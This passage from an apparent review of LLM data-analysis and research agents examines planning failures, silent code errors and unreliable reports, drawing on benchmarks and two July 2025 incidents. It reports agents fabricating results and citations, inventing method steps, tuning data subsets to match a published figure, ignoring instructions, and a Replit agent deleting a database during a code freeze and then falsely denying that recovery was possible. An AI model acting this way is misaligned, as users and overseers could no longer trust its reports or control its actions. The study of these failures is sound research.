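### Rewards for finishing

The third explanation is that training rewards models for finishing tasks. Developers often train models by trial and error on tasks that a program can score. The checking programs in the Data Agent Benchmark, for example, give credit only if the response contains the correct answer. If an agent has a 20% chance of guessing correctly, guessing earns an average of 0.2 points, while asking the user a question or admitting uncertainty earns nothing. A model trained on many tasks like this would learn to choose a workable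 approach and continue.

The agents' behaviour fits this account, because they almost never declined a question that was too hard for them. Only 1% of the wrong answers in the Data Agent Benchmark came from an agent that made no attempt. But their instructions could also explain this. Gemini 3.1 Pro's prompt required it to use a tool at every turn and to return an explanatory message only if it couldn't proceed.

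To separate the two causes, researchers would have to train the same model under different scoring rules, such as one that gives a small reward for useful questions, and compare the plans. None of the three benchmarks involved training, so this explanation has the weakest support.

### Revising the plan during the run

An obvious remedy for agents that stick to bad plans is to make them stop and reconsider. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) tested this in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* with agents that carry out tasks on live websites, such as finding a shop's nearest branch and saving it as the customer's home store.

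Aghzal and colleagues' agent first writes a list of subgoals. After working on each one, it has a language model check whether the subgoal has been achieved. If repeated attempts fail, the agent decides whether the plan is worth saving, then either writes new subgoals from that point onwards or discards the plan and starts again. The researchers allowed only one revision per task and tested three small models on 104 tasks. They report that this single revision substantially improved both the share of subgoals achieved and the share of tasks completed.

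The revised plans were no closer to the ones people had written for the same tasks. The share of steps in the human plans that had an exact counterpart in the plans of the main model, GPT-5 nano, fell from 60.6% before revision to 56.1% after it. The improvement therefore probably came from what the agent had learned about the website during its failed attempt, not from better planning in general.

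Unlike the data agents, these agents made plans that were too long. Their plans averaged 5.5 steps, against 3.0 for the human plans, and left out only 4.2% of the human steps. About 29% of the model's steps matched nothing in the human plan. The researchers reduced this to 15% by having the model write its plans in a formal planning language, in which each step specifies what must be true before it and what will be true after it. The longer plans suggest that agents don't make short plans for every kind of task. A missing step usually leaves an agent stuck on the wrong page of a website, but data-analysis code can run to the end without it.

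More steps don't guarantee better results in data analysis either. On the Data Agent Benchmark, GPT-5.5 typically wrote one large program and called its tools about 13 times per attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the data in many small steps, with about 30 calls per attempt, and scored nine points lower. The agents used different models and harnesses, so their styles of work may not explain the gap.

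Whether the check can reveal the fault matters more. The web agent revises its plan only after a subgoal has visibly failed. The agent with the job listings would have passed a similar check, because it correctly filtered the education column, which was its subgoal. A useful check would need information from outside the plan. For example, the agent could read 20 of the listings it had excluded to see whether any mentioned a degree.

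## Why can a sound plan still end in wrong code?

A coding agent can choose a suitable method, describe it correctly, and then write a program that does something else. On the Data Agent Benchmark, faulty code caused at least as many wrong answers as faulty plans. But the benchmark scored only the final answers, so the researchers had to work out afterwards where each attempt went wrong. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) graded the plan, the code and the write-up separately, using a medical dataset.

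### Repeating a published study

Wu and colleagues gave the agent data from a study whose results they already knew. *Insights From Survival Analyses During 12 Years* (Fu, Keenan and colleagues, 2020) had analysed 7,802 eyes with neovascular age-related macular degeneration, a disease in which abnormal blood vessels damage central vision. It measured how long a treated eye took to reach a score of 70 letters on a standard eye chart, how long it stayed at that level, and how long it took to fall to 35 letters. Wu's team could check the agent's code line by line because the data and the original program are public and some of the team had worked on the earlier study.

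These questions require survival analysis, which studies the time until an event. The cohort is the group of patients, or in this case eyes, in the analysis. A hazard ratio is the factor by which the rate of the event changes when a variable rises by one unit. Concordance is the share of comparable pairs in which the model correctly predicts which member has the event first, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

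The hazard ratios come from a Cox model:

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(*β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + …)

Here *h*(*t*) is the rate of the event at time *t*, *h*₀(*t*) is a baseline rate, and each *x* is a covariate, a variable such as age or vision at the first injection. The hazard ratio for *x*₁ is exp(*β*₁). In the original study, each extra five letters of starting vision was associated with a 43% higher rate of reaching 70 letters (a hazard ratio of 1.43).

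The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ran in three modes and at three levels of guidance. Chat is an ordinary conversation, Code writes and runs programs on the user's computer, and Cowork has the most freedom, including the choice of programming language. At the first level of guidance, the agent only proposed research questions. At the second, it received the three outcomes, wrote its own statistical plan and carried it out. At the third, it carried out a plan that the researchers had written. Three repeats of each combination made 27 runs, of which 18 called for code.

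The agent planned well. All nine of its own plans chose the right statistical methods, although they differed in how much detail they gave.

### How the silent errors arose

When the agent wrote its own plan, all six Chat and Code runs analysed 5,794 eyes for the first question, while the original program had used 5,978. Wu and colleagues traced the missing 184 eyes to a strict inequality. For example, if a study admits eyes with a starting score of up to 70 letters, `score <= 70` keeps the eyes at exactly 70, but `score < 70` drops them. Neither condition raises an error, and the concordance was 0.749, the same as in the original, even with 3% of the eyes missing.

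It's debatable how bad this error was. If the boundary was at 70 letters, an eye that starts there has already reached the target, so a statistician could defend excluding it. But the agent's plans hadn't specified the boundary, so who was in the study depended on a single character in the code.

The researchers' own plan did specify it, and this mostly solved the problem. According to the paper's text, every completed guided run matched the original cohort, but its results table lists one Cowork run with 5,809 eyes, 169 too few. By the table's count, seven of the eight completed runs matched, and another Cowork run failed completely.

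The guided runs had a different error. The researchers' plan divided each eye's history into intervals, with one row of data per interval. Statisticians use this format when a covariate changes over time, as the number of injections does. Every run that used the format included the injection count in the Cox formula, even though, according to the paper, the researchers had told the agent in the plan to leave it out and explained why.

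Adding a covariate changes what the other hazard ratios mean. The ratio for starting vision now compares eyes that have had the same number of injections so far. In four of the eight completed guided runs, this ratio was between 1.22 and 1.26, so the advantage of five extra letters appeared to be 22% to 26% instead of 43%. In the other four, it stayed close to 1.43.

But the paper is confusing about this covariate. Fu and colleagues reported a hazard ratio of 1.12 for injection number, so they must have included it in at least one model. The paper describes it as a required variable in a note under the results table, and lists a program that left it out among its examples of errors. If the plan did exclude it, the agent ignored a direct instruction; otherwise, the agent's mistake was in how it handled the variable.

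One guided Cowork run also switched from R to Python and split the eyes' histories into too many pieces. Its data had 83,088 rows instead of 35,949, and the concordance rose from 0.749 to 0.867.

Extra rows shouldn't affect concordance if the program keeps track of which rows belong to the same eye. Otherwise, they can raise it. In an invented example with three eyes, eye A reaches the target first. The model gave A a better chance than B, which was right, but a worse chance than C, which was wrong, so it ranked one of two pairs correctly and scores 0.5. If the program splits B's history into three rows and counts each as a separate eye, the model gets three of four pairs right and scores 0.75, even though its predictions haven't changed. A user would probably be pleased with the higher score and not look for a bug.

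The same run got the second question backwards. Its write-up stated that eyes with better starting vision kept their good vision for a shorter time, called this paradoxical, and explained it with confidence. It's easy to get the direction wrong here because the event changes from a good one to a bad one. In the first question the event is reaching 70 letters, so a hazard ratio above 1 is good news. In the second it is dropping below 70 letters, so a ratio above 1 is bad news. The write-up matched the program's output, so comparing the two would have revealed nothing. (Reports that contradict their own logs are a different problem.)

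Errors like these are common among failed analyses. *Fail Loudly* (2026) looked at 580 runs in which the data-science agent DS-STAR scored zero on one of three benchmarks. In 405 of them (70%), the agent delivered a normal-looking wrong result and reported no failure.

### One result in two units

Five of the runs with self-written plans gave a hazard ratio of 1.075 for starting vision, and the published ratio is 1.43. These are the same result in different units. The agent measured the effect of one letter on the eye chart, while eye doctors usually report the effect of five letters, or one line. A reader who compares the two figures without converting them could wrongly conclude that starting vision hardly matters.

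Hazard ratios multiply, because exp(5*β*) = exp(*β*)⁵, so five letters give 1.075⁵ ≈ 1.436. Adding 7.5% five times would give 1.375, which is too low because each increase applies to a rate that has already risen. The difference from the original program's 1.434 could be due to rounding, since any value from 1.0745 to 1.0755 rounds to 1.075, and that range gives 1.432 to 1.439 for five letters.

An automatic check that compared only the numbers would reject these five runs, although their estimates were right. It would also accept the four guided runs that had the injection count in the formula but still came out near 1.43. Someone has to read the formula to tell the two cases apart.

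### Detailed plans with poor programs

The agent's best plans led to some of its worst code.

| Run | The agent's plan | The agent's program |
|---|---|---|
| First Chat run | The most precise: measure vision per five letters and leave out the injection count | Treated vision as a set of categories and crashed |
| Second Cowork run | The most detailed | Included the injection count against its own plan, and gave a hazard ratio of 1.329 instead of 1.434 |
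| First Cowork run | The least specific | Used the correct cohort and gave a hazard ratio of 1.427 |

Part of the reason may be that a detailed plan gives the agent more instructions to break. If a plan never mentions injections, for example, the program can't contradict it on that point. If an agent followed each instruction 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would follow a plan with three instructions completely 73% of the time and one with twelve instructions 28% of the time.

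But these are the most striking cases from only nine plans. Wu and colleagues claim only that plan quality and code accuracy didn't rise and fall together in this small sample. They also used only one model and one dataset, which people had already cleaned. The results don't show that detail in a plan does harm, and the guided runs suggest that a precise rule about the cohort helps.

### Why repeating the run did not expose the error

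In the news experiment, three sessions with the same request produced three different pipelines, so a user comparing them would have seen that something was wrong. The six medical runs that lost 184 eyes from the analysis would have reassured the user instead, as two of the three Code runs were identical in every result the researchers list.

Repetition exposes errors that vary from run to run. If each run had an independent one-in-five chance of dropping those eyes, all six runs would drop them in about one of every 16,000 sets of six. But the runs weren't independent, because the same model read the same data and tended to fill the same gap in its instructions the same way. Switching to Cowork mode was more informative, since two of the three runs there kept all 5,978 eyes.

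Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, found much more variation. They gave OpenAI's Codex 5.2 the instructions from a 2016 statistics contest, in which each team wrote one program to estimate a treatment's effect in 7,700 simulated datasets. They generated 20 programs from the same prompt. Three failed to run, eight were about as accurate as the middling human entries, and two had typical errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations. The largest errors came partly from mistakes in how the code weighted the data, although weighting is a standard method for this problem.

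Anyone who ran two or three of these programs would probably have noticed a problem. But even though they varied so much, none of the 20 used Bayesian additive regression trees, a method that has repeatedly been among the best for this task.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) gives another reason not to treat agreement as proof. In its medical case study, the models that applied concepts most consistently were also more prone to mistakes that clinicians confirmed, even after the researchers controlled for benchmark scores.

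Wu and colleagues may have put too much trust in agreement themselves. They suggest that the agent's estimates of the median time to each outcome may be dependable because the runs gave nearly identical answers. The median time that eyes kept their good vision was 0.54 years in those runs, whereas Fu and colleagues had reported 1.1 years. The two studies may have defined this period differently, or the public program may not reproduce the published figure. But the agreement between the runs doesn't show which number is right.

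### Running diagnostics on request

A Cox model assumes that each hazard ratio stays the same over time. If an extra five letters help an eye only in the first year, a single ratio for all 12 years is misleading. Covariates can also overlap so much that the model can't separate their effects. Statisticians measure this overlap with the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − *R*²), where *R*² is the share of one covariate's variation that the others can predict. If the others predict 80%, the factor is 5.

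None of the original runs checked for either problem. In one Code run, the agent mentioned the assumption about constant ratios in its plan but never wrote the code to test it. When the researchers later told the agent to run diagnostics and fix what it found, it ran them in 17 of 18 runs. (The paper's results section gives this figure for the overlap check, but its discussion gives it for the test of constant ratios.) The agent could evidently run the tests but didn't do so unprompted.

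The diagnostics also showed that several variables in the original study violated the assumption. An agent could therefore match the reference exactly and still have a flawed model. Other answer keys have similar weaknesses. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes reference programs that filter the data or add a covariate even though the task doesn't mention it, so an agent that followed its instructions could be marked wrong.

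These tests wouldn't have caught most of the errors in the medical study because they check the model, not the rows that went into it. A Cox model of 5,794 eyes can pass all of them. Wu and colleagues therefore propose a separate safeguard for each type of error. The table omits errors that arose in the write-ups.

| Error | Example | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated plans share the same gaps | All three Code plans were unclear about the units for vision | Compare plans from different modes |
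| The plan is vague | The injection count "may be used" | Give firm instructions |
| The program departs from the plan | Vision entered as categories | Have an expert compare the formula with the plan |
| The cohort has the wrong boundary | 184 missing eyes | State whether the boundary value counts |
| The agent changes the programming language | A concordance of 0.867 | Specify the language and check the number of rows |
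| The agent includes something it should omit | The injection count in the formula | Give the reason for the omission and check the formula |
| The agent doesn't test its assumptions | No diagnostics in the original runs | Put the tests in the plan |

The researchers' plan had already given a reason for leaving out the injection count, and the agent included it anyway. Checking the formula is therefore a more promising suggestion than giving reasons in the plan.

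### The right number from the wrong data

A program can even produce the published answer without testing the published claim. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces AUTOMAT, a benchmark built from 85 claims in that field. An agent receives a claim, its source paper and sometimes the original data or code, and has to reproduce the result. A language model then grades the attempt from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as a success. The best of five agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded 53% of the time, and Codex with GPT-5.4 succeeded 23%.

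One claim was that a model for predicting which phases an alloy will contain was about 89% accurate on test samples with temperatures between 1250 and 1450. The agent loaded the correct model and measured accuracy in the correct way. It then had to select the samples in this range, but the data had 35 unlabelled columns and the temperatures had been rescaled.

In the original analysis, the temperature was in the last column, and the formula *T* = 1041*x* + 850 converted the stored value *x* back into a temperature. The range from 1250 to 1450 corresponds to *x* values of about 0.384 to 0.576. The agent instead looked for a column that resembled temperature and picked the wrong one. It then tried several ranges, including 0.35 to 0.60 and 0.40 to 0.55, and kept the one whose accuracy was closest to the published figure, which gave a final answer of 0.8894.

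This agreement is weak evidence because the agent used the published number to choose the data. An agent that tries enough subsets will eventually find one that scores about 0.89. If the model is roughly that accurate on the whole test set, almost any subset will score about the same. The result shows that the model does well on some samples, but not that it does well at those temperatures. The grader noticed that the column was wrong but still gave the attempt a 4, which counted as a success.

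In another AUTOMAT task, a wrong detail stopped the agent altogether. The agent needed three data files and knew that the one for bromine was version 1.4. It assumed that the files for caesium and lead were also version 1.4, searched for files that didn't exist, and concluded that the calculation was impossible.

### Are planning and coding separate processes?

Wu and colleagues suggest that language models plan and write code through "functionally distinct" processes, though they accept that other explanations are possible, such as a limited context window. They support this with a comparison of code from three programming assistants and a study of how companies use such tools, but neither is an obvious source for a claim about a model's inner workings. Their own experiment shows that one run can produce both a good plan and a bad program, but it can't show why.

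A simpler explanation is that a plan is only text in the context window, and the basic loop doesn't check the next action against it. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied 21,120 runs in which agents repaired software. The standard plan was to find the fault, reproduce it, fix it and test the fix. Without a plan, the agents fell back on habits from their training. One model kept reproducing the fault first even when given a plan that put the fix before the reproduction. Repeating the standard plan every five steps led to more successful repairs, which suggests that plans lose influence as the context fills.

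Longer plans are also harder to follow. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had agents write a plan and then carry it out in an ordinary ReAct loop. On a set of web tasks, one model completed all its steps in order in 62% of runs with the shortest plans, but in only 4% of runs with plans of more than ten steps. Some departures may have been sensible responses to what the agent found, but the pattern fits the medical runs in which the most detailed plans failed.

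Habit could also explain the injection count. Programs that divide a patient's history into intervals usually do so to include a covariate that changes over time, so the model has probably seen many examples with such a covariate in the formula. The plan asked for the intervals without the covariate. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that models followed more than 99% of instructions that matched common coding habits, and about nine percentage points fewer of those that went against them. Models also seemed to follow "use X" more easily than "do not use Y". Telling a model to avoid a word can even make the word more likely. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) found this in 27% of the cases it examined where a model had used a forbidden word.

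Researchers could test this by replacing the instruction to leave out the injection count with a complete list of the variables that belong in the formula. If the agent then got the formula right, the original instruction's wording would explain the error better than a divide between planning and coding.

Some plans also lack details that the program needs. Huang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 read the AUTOMAT papers and files without running anything. A language model gave Claude 4.88 out of 5 for understanding the claims, but only 3.83 for identifying the settings needed to reproduce them. For 28 of the 85 claims, Claude scored well on understanding the goal but poorly on the method and settings. These plans would look sound to a reader, but the agent would have to guess the missing details while writing the code.

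Software that holds agents to each step of their plans should help if they fail by drifting from those plans, but the evidence is mixed. Oota and colleagues raised the success rate on simulated household tasks from 48% to 92% with a harness that enforced the type of plan the agent had chosen. However, the type that worked best on those tasks tries several plans and keeps the most promising attempt, so some of the gain may come from the extra tries. On AUTOMAT, a harness that separated planning from execution and ran the planned steps in order did no better overall than ordinary Claude Code with the same model. A harness can make an agent carry out a step such as "filter by temperature" without telling it which column contains the temperature.

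## Why do agents report work they did not do?

The report can be wrong even when the plan and the code are sound, because the model writes it as a separate piece of text. In the news experiment, for example, Claude Code listed name counts that no script had produced. Researchers often call such inventions hallucinations, but they also use the word for many other errors. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) applies it to any fictitious or mistaken operation that an agent performs with too much confidence, including misreading the user's goal and making a bad plan.

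Suppose a user has files from twelve hospitals and asks an agent how long patients stay on average.

| Type of failure | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Fabricated result | Reports an average of 5.2 days, although its script never ran |
| Unsupported claim | Reports that it removed duplicate records, although its script kept them |
| Stand-in data | Can't open two of the files, so it makes up plausible records for those hospitals and averages all twelve |
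| Failed step treated as done | Overlooks an error while copying two of the files, and reports an average for twelve hospitals that covers only ten |

These types can overlap. Generating data is a normal way to test a method, so stand-in data misleads only if the report presents it as real or draws conclusions about the world from it.

### Comparing 800 reports with their files

In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for these failures by comparing agents' reports with the code, data and logs behind them. Their benchmark, AutoResearchEval, has 100 research tasks based on published papers in seven fields. Each task describes what scientists believed before the paper and what they couldn't explain, but leaves out the paper's findings. One task is to find out whether volcanic ash can bury enough carbon in the soil to offset the carbon dioxide from the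 eruption. Thirty tasks have a measurable target, such as an accuracy to beat, and the other 70 are open-ended.

The researchers tested eight combinations of harness and model. Six models ran in Claude Code: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, and the Chinese models Qwen3.7-Max, GLM-5.2, MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini ran in Codex, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash ran in Gemini CLI. Each combination attempted each task once, for a total of 800 runs averaging 92 steps each. The agent had to form a hypothesis, search the literature, run an experiment, analyse the results, write a paper and review it. For the open-ended tasks, the instructions included the words "never fabricate a plausible-looking number".

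Experts read complete runs, wrote down every failure they saw, and sorted them into 45 patterns, ranging from crashes and shallow literature searches to invented data. The average run contained about 16 of these. Engineering problems such as crashes made up only 7.9% of the total, so most failures were in work that looked finished.

### How reliable the automated judge was

Reading all 800 runs by hand would have taken too long, so the researchers had another agent, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, review them. This judge received each run's logs, code, data and report, and could repeat calculations. It had to cite evidence for each problem it listed, such as a line number or an exact value.

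To check the judge, three experts labelled 50 of the runs themselves. The judge agreed with them on 92.1% of the labels. This sounds better than it is, because most patterns are absent from most runs, and two judges can agree on many absences by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

Here *a* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance. The judge's kappa was 0.75, which implies that chance would have produced about 68% agreement, since (0.921 − 0.684) / (1 − 0.684) = 0.75. The experts reached a kappa of 0.85 among themselves after five rounds of labelling and revising the definitions.

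The judge found about 81% of the failures the experts had labeled, and about 85% of the failures it reported were also in the experts' labels. The same model found 64% when it read only the transcript and answered in a single call, so access to the files and a detailed procedure evidently helped a lot.

The rates should be treated as rough. The experts refined the definitions on the same 50 runs that they used to check the judge, so agreement on new runs may be lower. Fei and colleagues also don't give the agreement for each pattern. A more worrying problem is that an automatic check normally rejected any analysis that listed fewer than 28 problems, and the judge then had to list at least five more than before. This may have led it to count minor faults. The researchers never gave the judge papers written by people, which surely contain some of the same faults, so nobody knows what a normal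 score would be.

### Claims the files do not support

In 77.5% of the runs, the agent's conclusion didn't follow from its work. For example, an agent using Claude Sonnet 5 counted documents that mentioned three particular technologies together. It found 29, compared with about 51 expected if the mentions were independent, and concluded that researchers had mostly studied the technologies in isolation. But documents tend to cluster by topic, so three narrow terms would probably appear together less often than chance would predict in almost any collection. The agent did count the documents, but it read too much into the result, as people often do. The 77.5% figure therefore measures how often agents drew unsupported conclusions, not how often they reported work they hadn't done.

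In 72.1% of runs, the code differed fundamentally from the method the agent described. In a task about gravitational waves, the agent using Gemini 3.5 Flash claimed to have used an advanced theory called second-order self-force, and cited a real paper that calculates it. Its code instead contained a simple polynomial with coefficients typed in by hand. The agent then concluded that the second-order theory was essential for a planned space detector, but its own coefficients had determined the size of the effect.

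In 60.5% of the runs, the report contained claims that the judge couldn't trace to any code or log. In one run, GPT-5 mini had to estimate how much energy a neural network would save if half its connections were removed. Its report gave a figure of about 596 picojoules. The results file gave 1,191.4 for this network, the same as for the original one, so the calculation showed no saving. Half of 1,191.4 is 595.7, which suggests the agent halved the number while writing. The agent did mention assuming that the hardware would skip the missing connections, but no code had tested this.

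Agents also invented whole steps. In a comparison of two historical texts on heredity, DeepSeek-V4-Pro described a robustness check in which it had catalogued 30 passages from one text and 14 from the other. The code contained no catalogue, only about twenty scores that the agent itself had assigned. Fei and colleagues found invented citations or method steps in 39.0% of the runs.

A step can also run without affecting the result. GLM-5.2 had to learn how a system behaves from noisy observations. Its program estimated a key constant as 8.004, then discarded the estimate and used the textbook value of 8. One of its error scores was exactly zero, which would be impossible for a model learned from noisy data. A log would show that the estimation step had run, so someone would have to trace the estimate through the program to see that it had no effect.

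### Fabrication varied more than other false claims

Fabricated results were much rarer, appearing in 125 of the 800 runs (15.6%), and the rate varied greatly between models. Each model attempted 100 tasks, so the numbers in this table are also percentages.

| Model | Fabricated results | Conclusion does not follow from the work | Code does not match the method | Claims with no trace in code or logs |
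|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 | 80 | 63 | 49 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 | 75 | 74 | 46 |
| GLM-5.2 | 6 | 72 | 70 | 51 |
| GPT-5 mini | 6 | 73 | 54 | 66 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 19 | 81 | 75 | 61 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 23 | 81 | 72 | 66 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29 | 81 | 82 | 68 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 36 | 77 | 87 | 77 |

The twelvefold difference in fabricated results is too large to be chance. The 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 8% for the two Claude models and 27% to 46% for Qwen3.7-Max. The judge was also a Claude model and may have been biased, but the bias would have to be very strong to explain the whole gap.

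Fei and colleagues conclude that unsupported claims were about equally common in all eight systems. Conclusions that didn't follow from the work ranged only from 72 to 81, which fits this, but the last two columns vary more. The researchers also count two further patterns as unsupported claims: experiments that don't test the hypothesis, and side effects of the code reported as findings. With all five patterns combined, the systems averaged between 2.9 and 3.5 unsupported claims per run, so the researchers' conclusion holds for the total.

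A model that rarely fabricates results can still be unreliable in other ways. GPT-5 mini fabricated results in only 6 runs, but used invented or untraceable sources in 61 and made up citations or method steps in 66. Claude Opus 4.8 exaggerated its findings or hid negative results in 86 runs, more than any other model except Gemini 3.5 Flash. A user of Opus 4.8 could be fairly confident that a number in the report came from a real calculation, but would still need to check how the agent obtained it and what it meant.

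### A meta-analysis with made-up data

One of MiniMax-M3's runs shows how an agent can run a real calculation on an invented number. The agent was doing a meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies into one estimate. It needed the average weight gain for each group in a set of feeding trials, and a measure of how much the animals varied. But one paper's tables were images. When the agent asked its web tool for the numbers, the tool returned a message saying that they weren't readable and that "I cannot fabricate or estimate these numbers."

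The agent then made up the numbers in its code. A comment in the script assumed that the control group had gained about 2,800 grams, and another mentioned a control figure of about 3,110 grams from a trial report. The agent filled in averages for the other groups from general remarks in the papers. Its script used these figures to calculate Hedges' *g*, a standard measure of the difference between two groups:

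*g* = *J* × (mean of treated group − mean of control group) / *s*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the two groups combined, and *J* is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples. The agent reported an effect of +0.29 at a dose of 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to +0.94. At 15% it reported a harmful effect of −2.55, with a *p*-value of 0.047, just below the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

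The assumed control figure can reverse the result. Suppose the treated animals gained 2,950 grams and the standard deviation was 200 grams. Ignoring *J*, the effect is +0.75 if the control gain is 2,800 grams, but −0.8 if it is 3,110 grams, which makes the same treatment appear harmful. The confidence interval doesn't reflect this uncertainty because it treats the inputs as real measurements and covers only the variation from sampling some of the animals.

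Fei and colleagues describe this as a borderline case, because some of the inputs were genuine and the agent called the step a "reconstruction". Software that blocked any report based on a script that never ran would still accept this one, since the script did run and produced the effect sizes. To catch the problem, a checker would have to trace each input back to the paper it supposedly came from. The agent could instead have left the trial out and explained why.

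### When stand-in data decides the answer

Other agents used stand-in data more openly. GLM-5.2 had to calculate the carbon footprint of argan oil but couldn't find how much energy it takes to press the oil. It used figures for rapeseed and coconut instead and disclosed this as a limitation. The approximation was reasonable, but the agent had stopped searching early and hadn't tried the standard databases for such data.

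Disclosure helps less when the agent's assumptions determine the result. Claude Sonnet 5 simulated 400 farmers to compare private buyers with cooperatives. It set the reliability of payment at 0.72 for private buyers and 0.9 for cooperatives, and also gave cooperatives more stable contracts. In the simulation, the two systems differed in how well they included farmers. The statistics were careful and the code was available, but the paper contained no evidence about farming. When the agent reviewed its own paper, it admitted that its assumptions had produced the gap and that it hadn't shown any difference between real buyers and real cooperatives.

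AutoResearchEval does not count stand-in data separately. The closest pattern is circular validation, which the judge found in 69.0% of the runs. That pattern includes testing a model on data the agent generated itself, but also other shortcuts, such as the constant GLM-5.2 took from a textbook.

### Finding a flaw and reporting the result anyway

In the most common of the 45 patterns, which appeared in 82.5% of the runs, the agent found a serious flaw while reviewing its paper and left it in place. One agent compared a simple model with a neural network for predicting the energy needed to heat and cool a building. The simple model's error was 22.4% lower, but the neural network had almost certainly failed to train. It explained less than 8% of the variation in the data, and the agent itself noted that more than 60% was typical. In its review, the agent called the main finding "uninterpretable",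 yet it still opened the abstract with the 22.4% figure.

Claude Opus 4.8 did something similar in a chemistry task. It reported that its model could tell two mirror-image forms of a molecule apart by an energy difference of about 2.0 kilocalories per mole, while the difference in a control was exactly zero. According to its review, the control could only have given zero because the agent had used identical sets of positions for both forms, and single energy estimates varied by about 9 kilocalories per mole. The agent still presented the contrast as robust in its conclusion.

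The design of the test probably raised this rate. In the open-ended tasks, each agent had to finish its paper, then add a review naming the weakest point in its argument. The review instructions didn't require it to repeat the analysis or rewrite the abstract. The instructions did call for a cautious conclusion if the evidence was weak, so they don't justify an unqualified headline. A fairer test would require a revised paper after the review.

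When reviewing, the agent missed a fatal flaw in 62.8% of the runs. MiniMax-M3 miscalculated statistical power, the chance that a study will detect a real effect, as 23% when the standard formula gives roughly 8% to 14%. In its review, it praised this calculation as the strongest part of the paper. GLM-5.2 skipped one review and left the words "To be filled in" where the criticism should have been.

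### Invented results in everyday data science

The research tasks in AutoResearchEval are unusually open-ended, but invented results also appear in more routine work. *DSAEval* (2026) tested 13 models on 641 problems from 285 datasets. The problems included cleaning a table, forecasting a time series and classifying images. GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the reasoning, code and results. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged 8.16 out of 10.

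In failed runs, the researchers found that agents had reported accuracy scores, model settings and other results that the code never produced. They call this "result hallucination and failure masking", because the invented figures hide the code's failure. They don't report how often this happened, but they did count the weaknesses that the judges mentioned in imperfect runs, and the most common was an incomplete answer, at 52.1%.

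The judges also had to decide whether each report matched the output of its code. *DSAEval* doesn't give totals for these decisions, and one of its examples shows why they might not be reliable. A model had to forecast a wind turbine's power output, and its average error was 77%, against 2.6% in the answer key. The judge marked the report as inconsistent and wrote that the code hadn't produced the reported figures, but in the next sentence it wrote that the code had calculated them correctly. It seems to have mistaken a result that differed from the answer key for one the agent had made up.

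The question was also faulty. It required training a model on the first 5,000 measurements and testing it on the "next" 15, but identified those as numbers 1,000 to 1,014, which are in the training data. An agent could give an unexpected answer to such a question without inventing anything. To measure fabrication properly, a judge has to compare the report with the code's output, whether or not the answer is right.

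### Two incidents from July 2025

False reports can do more damage when an agent has access to live systems. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from the software company Replit when it deleted a database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, which should have prevented changes. The agent then claimed that rolling back the database could not restore the data. This was false, and Lemkin recovered the data. SFist (2025) reported that Replit attributed the agent's claim to hallucination.

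Lemkin also accused the agent of creating more than 4,000 fake users, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database's *AI goes rogue* (2025). When Lemkin questioned it, the agent explained the deletion by saying it had panicked when its queries returned nothing. This explanation is weak evidence of what happened, because the agent generated it in the same way as the claim about the rollback, and neither shows that the agent had checked anything.

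In the same month, the product manager Anuraag Gupta lost files to Gemini CLI. The agent tried to create a folder, the command failed, and the agent continued as though the folder existed. According to the AI Incident Database's *Gemini CLI* page, it then moved Gupta's files one after another, and the moves overwrote all but one of them. A likely reason is that on many systems, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist gives the file the folder's name. Each later file then replaces the one before it.

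Lin and colleagues have a formula that describes this kind of error. An agent makes its plan *p*ₜ from its goal *g* and its belief state *b*ₜ, which is its own record of its surroundings:

*p*ₜ = Φ(*b*ₜ, *g*)

The formula leaves out the true state of the disk. If the agent's record includes a folder that doesn't exist, every later plan can fit that record and still destroy files. The agent didn't need to invent anything to go wrong, and listing the folder's contents before moving the files would have exposed the mistake.

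### Filling gaps in the text

One explanation for fabricated results is that a language model generates text that is likely to follow what is already in its context. The results section of a report nearly always contains numbers. If the context includes a real number, the model can copy it, but if a script never ran, a made-up number may still be the most likely continuation.

This fits the halved energy figure, the invented name counts and the early tests of ReAct, in which the model's failures no longer included invented facts once it could look things up.

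Text prediction explains why a model can produce a plausible number without a source, but not why some models do so much more often than others. All eight systems in AutoResearchEval generate text by prediction, yet Qwen3.7-Max fabricated results twelve times as often as Claude Opus 4.8 (36 runs versus 3).

Instructions can widen the gap between what agents report and what they did. *DSAEval* limited agents to 20 steps, required a final report and forbade them to omit numerical results from it. An agent whose code was still failing at the last step could follow these instructions only by inventing results. An explicit ban on fabrication doesn't solve the problem, since agents in AutoResearchEval fabricated results despite one. Researchers could test whether the reporting requirement increases fabrication by giving agents the same tasks with two report templates, only one of which lets them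 write "not computed".

### Rewards for a report that looks complete

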